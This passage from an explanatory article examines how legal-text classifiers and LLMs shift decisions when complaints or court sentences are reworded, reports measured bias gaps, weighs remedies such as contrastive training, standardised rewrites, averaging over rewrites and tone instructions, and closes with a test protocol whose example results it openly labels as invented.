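| With synonyms and antonyms | 84.0% | 26.7% | 35.5% |

Training with synonyms made BERT much steadier, but it also missed more real changes in meaning. Ordinary accuracy hardly moved, so it gave no sign of the problem. The version in the last row used this loss:

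loss = task loss + α × d(x, r(x)) + β × max(0, m − d(x, c(x))).

Here r(x) is a rewrite of the original text x that keeps its meaning, c(x) is a rewrite that changes it, and d is the distance between the model's internal representations of two texts. The α term pulls the paraphrase closer to the original. The β term pushes the changed text away until it is at least a distance m from the original. Trained this way, BERT was steadier than after normal training and missed fewer real changes in meaning. However, synonyms still caused errors more often than after training with synonyms alone. In the overruling task, a developer could pair each plain paraphrase with a sentence such as "We decline to overrule *Harlow*".

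The wrong positive control can miss this kind of damage. *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (2026) found that training did not reduce the response to some answer-changing edits, and recommends testing with edits of the same form as the training edits. The study is about graphs, but the advice makes sense for text. If the training paraphrases replaced verbs, the test should include verb replacements that change the legal meaning, such as "may" for "shall". A classifier could overlook that change and still respond to a new sentence about a bank's error.

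### Rewriting every input into one style

A firm that can't retrain its model can have an LLM rewrite every text in the same style before classification. Priest tested this on 500 of the consumer complaints, each written in 36 social styles. GPT-4o-mini rewrote all 18,000 versions in plain, neutral, polite English with the events in order. Each rewrite took one extra call, about as large as the call that made the decision.

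The table shows the average difference in remedy score, which runs from 0 for no action to 2 for money.

| Gap | As written | One standard style |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, college over high school | 0.031 | 0.002 |
| GPT-4o-mini, high over low status | 0.024 | 0.003 |
| Jev, old over young | 0.015 | −0.012 |
| Jev, college over high school | 0.008 | −0.007 |

After rewriting, GPT-4o-mini's education gap fell by 94% and its status gap by 87%. The gaps fell less for decisions about money, from 0.63 to 0.14 percentage points for education and from 0.80 to 0.42 for status. A repeat on 100 complaints was too imprecise to confirm the reductions. Jev's age and education gaps reversed direction and were almost as large as before, so a firm using Jev would have replaced one small bias with another. The rewrites kept some traces of the original style, particularly in vocabulary.

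Rewriting complaints in a standard style did not make individual decisions clearly steadier. The average difference in remedy score between two versions of a complaint fell from 0.147 to 0.138 for GPT-4o-mini, which could be chance, and went from 0.084 to 0.085 for Jev. Priest suggests that a standardising rewrite is a new paraphrase, so it removes some signs of the writer's background but introduces new incidental wording. In the whole experiment, which also used two other standard styles, only 799 of 55,800 rewrites exactly matched another.

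Both systems responded about as strongly to changed facts after standardisation as before. But at least one of the two LLM auditors flagged a material change of fact in 6.5% of the standardised texts, so a firm would need to keep the original complaints and check the rewrites.

An LLM can instead rewrite inputs to resemble the classifier's training texts, which extends the idea of rewriting uncertain court sentences in legal language. *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting* tried this and averaged the results for the rewritten and original texts. Its closest test of register alone used news stories rewritten as social media posts, on which BERT gained only 1.15 percentage points. The prompt also allowed the LLM to "change the details of the text if necessary", which would be unacceptable for a tenant's complaint.

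### Averaging over several rewrites

A program can also classify the original and m rewrites, then average the probabilities for each label k:

average pₖ = (pₖ(x) + pₖ(r₁(x)) + … + pₖ(rₘ(x))) / (m + 1).

It returns the label with the highest average. If the model gives only labels, the program can take a majority vote.

Priest rewrote each complaint in three standard styles (plain, formal and simple) and averaged the three decisions, leaving out the original wording. The average difference in score between two versions fell by 18% for GPT-4o-mini and 19% for Jev, compared with using the complaints as written. But a majority vote among GPT-4o-mini's three decisions lowered the chance of different monetary decisions only from 4.1% to 3.6%. The 95% confidence interval for this improvement runs from −0.2 to 1.2 percentage points, so there may have been no improvement.

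Averaging scores across the three styles can make them steadier without changing who gets paid. Suppose a decision to award money scores 2 and a decision to take no action scores 0. If one version of a complaint wins money in two of the three styles and another version wins it in one, their average scores are 1.33 and 0.67. These are much closer than the 2 and 0 that two single decisions might have given, but under a majority vote, only the first version would receive money.

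Averaging any three decisions would have helped somewhat, even if all three used the same text. If each score has variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of the average of n scores is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

If three scores were uncorrelated, averaging them would reduce the standard deviation by 42%. Jev's 19% reduction implies a correlation of about 0.5, assuming the average difference shrinks in proportion to the standard deviation. On that assumption, even averaging unlimited rewrites would give a reduction of only about 30%, because all rewrites of the same version share the rest of the variation.

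Priest did not compare the three styles with three repeats of one text, but *Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs* (Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler, 2026) made a similar comparison on six general benchmarks. Asking Claude 4.5 Haiku the same question several times and taking a vote raised accuracy by 0.92 percentage points over a single answer. Voting over paraphrased questions raised it by 1.79 points, so about half the gain required no rewording.

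Kozodoi and colleagues recommend starting with four paraphrases, which requires four answers from the model and one extra call to write the paraphrases. Stronger models benefit less. On a multilingual test, the gain was 2.75 points for Haiku and 0.25 for Claude 4.5 Opus. They also warn that voting can amplify confident errors. If 70% of possible wordings lead a model to the wrong label, a majority vote over three independent wordings will be wrong 78% of the time.

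### Telling the model to ignore tone

An instruction to ignore tone is very easy to add to a prompt. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (Ioannou, Shiamishis and colleagues, 2025) included one in a test of Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model labelled 300 clauses from online terms of service in each of four languages as clearly fair, potentially unfair or clearly unfair. Accuracy rose from about 44% with the basic prompt to about 66% with the strictest one in English, and from about 52% to 65% in Polish. The gains in German and Italian fell between these two.

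In the stricter prompts, Ioannou and colleagues told the model not to let "tone, phrasing, or politeness" influence it, but they also told it to judge strictly by legal implications and the effect on consumers. In the strictest prompt, they added that it should not hesitate to choose a strong label. Under the basic prompt, Gemini had often rated clauses as fairer than they were, and these other instructions address that fault more directly than the one about tone does. The researchers also used the same clauses with every prompt, without rewording them for this comparison. The results therefore can't show whether the model became less sensitive to tone.

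A test of the instruction would run original and reworded clauses under two prompts that are identical except that only one includes the sentence about tone. If the instruction works, the change rate should be lower with it. A third prompt, with an irrelevant sentence of similar length instead, would show how much any edit to the prompt affects the results. General appeals to fairness are evidently not enough, because Priest's prompt included an instruction to be fair and impartial and the systems still responded to style.

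The instruction is also partly wrong for consumer contracts. European law requires plain, intelligible terms, so a clause's phrasing can be relevant to whether it is fair.

### Asking for the facts and involving a person

None of these remedies can supply a fact that the writer left out, but a form can collect it with questions such as "Did your landlord give you written notice?" and "On what date?" A classifier, or a program that applies a fixed rule, then works from the answers. Liu and colleagues used fixed-rule programs to label their training notes, and the same findings always produced the same grade. Branting and colleagues' study of complaints about attorneys is also somewhat encouraging, because the staff's allegation codes predicted the outcome much better than the complainants' own words did.

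Structured intake can fail if an LLM fills in the form from a letter, because the letter's wording can affect what the LLM extracts. With ten fields, each correct 98% of the time and independent of the others, only 82% of forms would be entirely correct, so the customer should check the answers. Some questions also require legal judgement, such as whether a text message counts as written notice. A fixed form may also have no place for an unusual but decisive fact. There seems to be no published test of how this approach handles rewording in law, so the case for it rests mostly on reasoning.

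A firm can also send a case to a person whenever rewrites of it lead to different decisions, rather than when confidence falls below a threshold, as in selective prediction. If three versions of a case don't all get the same yes-or-no decision, exactly two of the three pairs disagree. The share of cases sent for review is therefore 1.5 times the chance that two versions disagree. At GPT-4o-mini's rate of 3.8%, a person would review 5.7% of cases, or 57 of 1,000 complaints.

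Sending a complaint to a reviewer when three versions of it lead to different decisions would catch only some of the unstable cases. GPT-4o-mini's monetary decisions varied across the 36 styles for 146 of 1,000 complaints, and three versions would reveal about 39% of those. If all three versions led to the same wrong decision, nobody would review it. The reviewer should also read the original complaint because, as Priest notes, standardising removes signs of distress that may identify a vulnerable customer.

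### A test protocol for a legal team

A legal team could test a classifier, with or without one of these remedies, as follows. The example uses the overruling task.

1. Choose 600 sentences that the classifier did not see in training, half of them overruling. Fix the prompts, settings and pass marks before looking at any results.
2. Score every original twice to measure random variation.
3. Write a paraphrase in judicial language and a plain version of each sentence, matched for length and the share of words changed. Use two LLMs, with each writing both versions for half the sentences, because one LLM's habits can look like an effect of register.
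4. Have a lawyer change the legal effect of 200 originals with the smallest possible edit, such as "decline to overrule" for "overrule".
5. Flag doubtful rewrites by checking entailment in both directions. Have two lawyers label all the flagged rewrites, all those whose label changed and a random 200 of the rest. They should see these in mixed order, without the original sentence or the classifier's label.
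6. Exclude rewrites whose correct label has changed, and use the random sample to estimate how many such rewrites remain among those the lawyers didn't read.

With 600 sentences, a change rate of 10% has a 95% confidence interval of about 7.6% to 12.4%. The test would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 4 percentage points between the plain and judicial versions if 8% of sentences changed label only in the plain version and 4% only in the judicial one. Much smaller effects need more texts. A tester would need about 5,800 complaints to measure a gap of half a percentage point in monetary awards to within half a point, with only two versions per complaint and a 3.8% chance of disagreement.

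The team should report the change rate, the average gap and the response to real changes separately. These results are invented and assume that every rewrite passed the meaning check:

| Comparison with the original | Labels changed | Became "overruling" | Became "not overruling" | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same text scored again | 6 of 600 (1%) | 3 | 3 | 0.0 points |
| Judicial paraphrase | 60 of 600 (10%) | 28 | 32 | −0.7 points |
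| Plain version | 84 of 600 (14%) | 20 | 64 | −7.3 points |
| Legal effect changed | 170 of 200 (85%) | – | – | – |

The average gap is the change in the share of sentences labelled "overruling". Rewording sentences in plain language changes the share of them labelled "overruling" mostly by removing that label, so the classifier would miss many plainly worded overrulings, even though the proportion of labels that change is only 4 percentage points higher than with a judicial paraphrase.

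After applying a remedy, the team should repeat the test with new sentences and an LLM it did not use for training or standardising. If the change rate for plain versions falls from 14% to 5% but the response to real changes falls from 85% to 60%, the team should reject the remedy.
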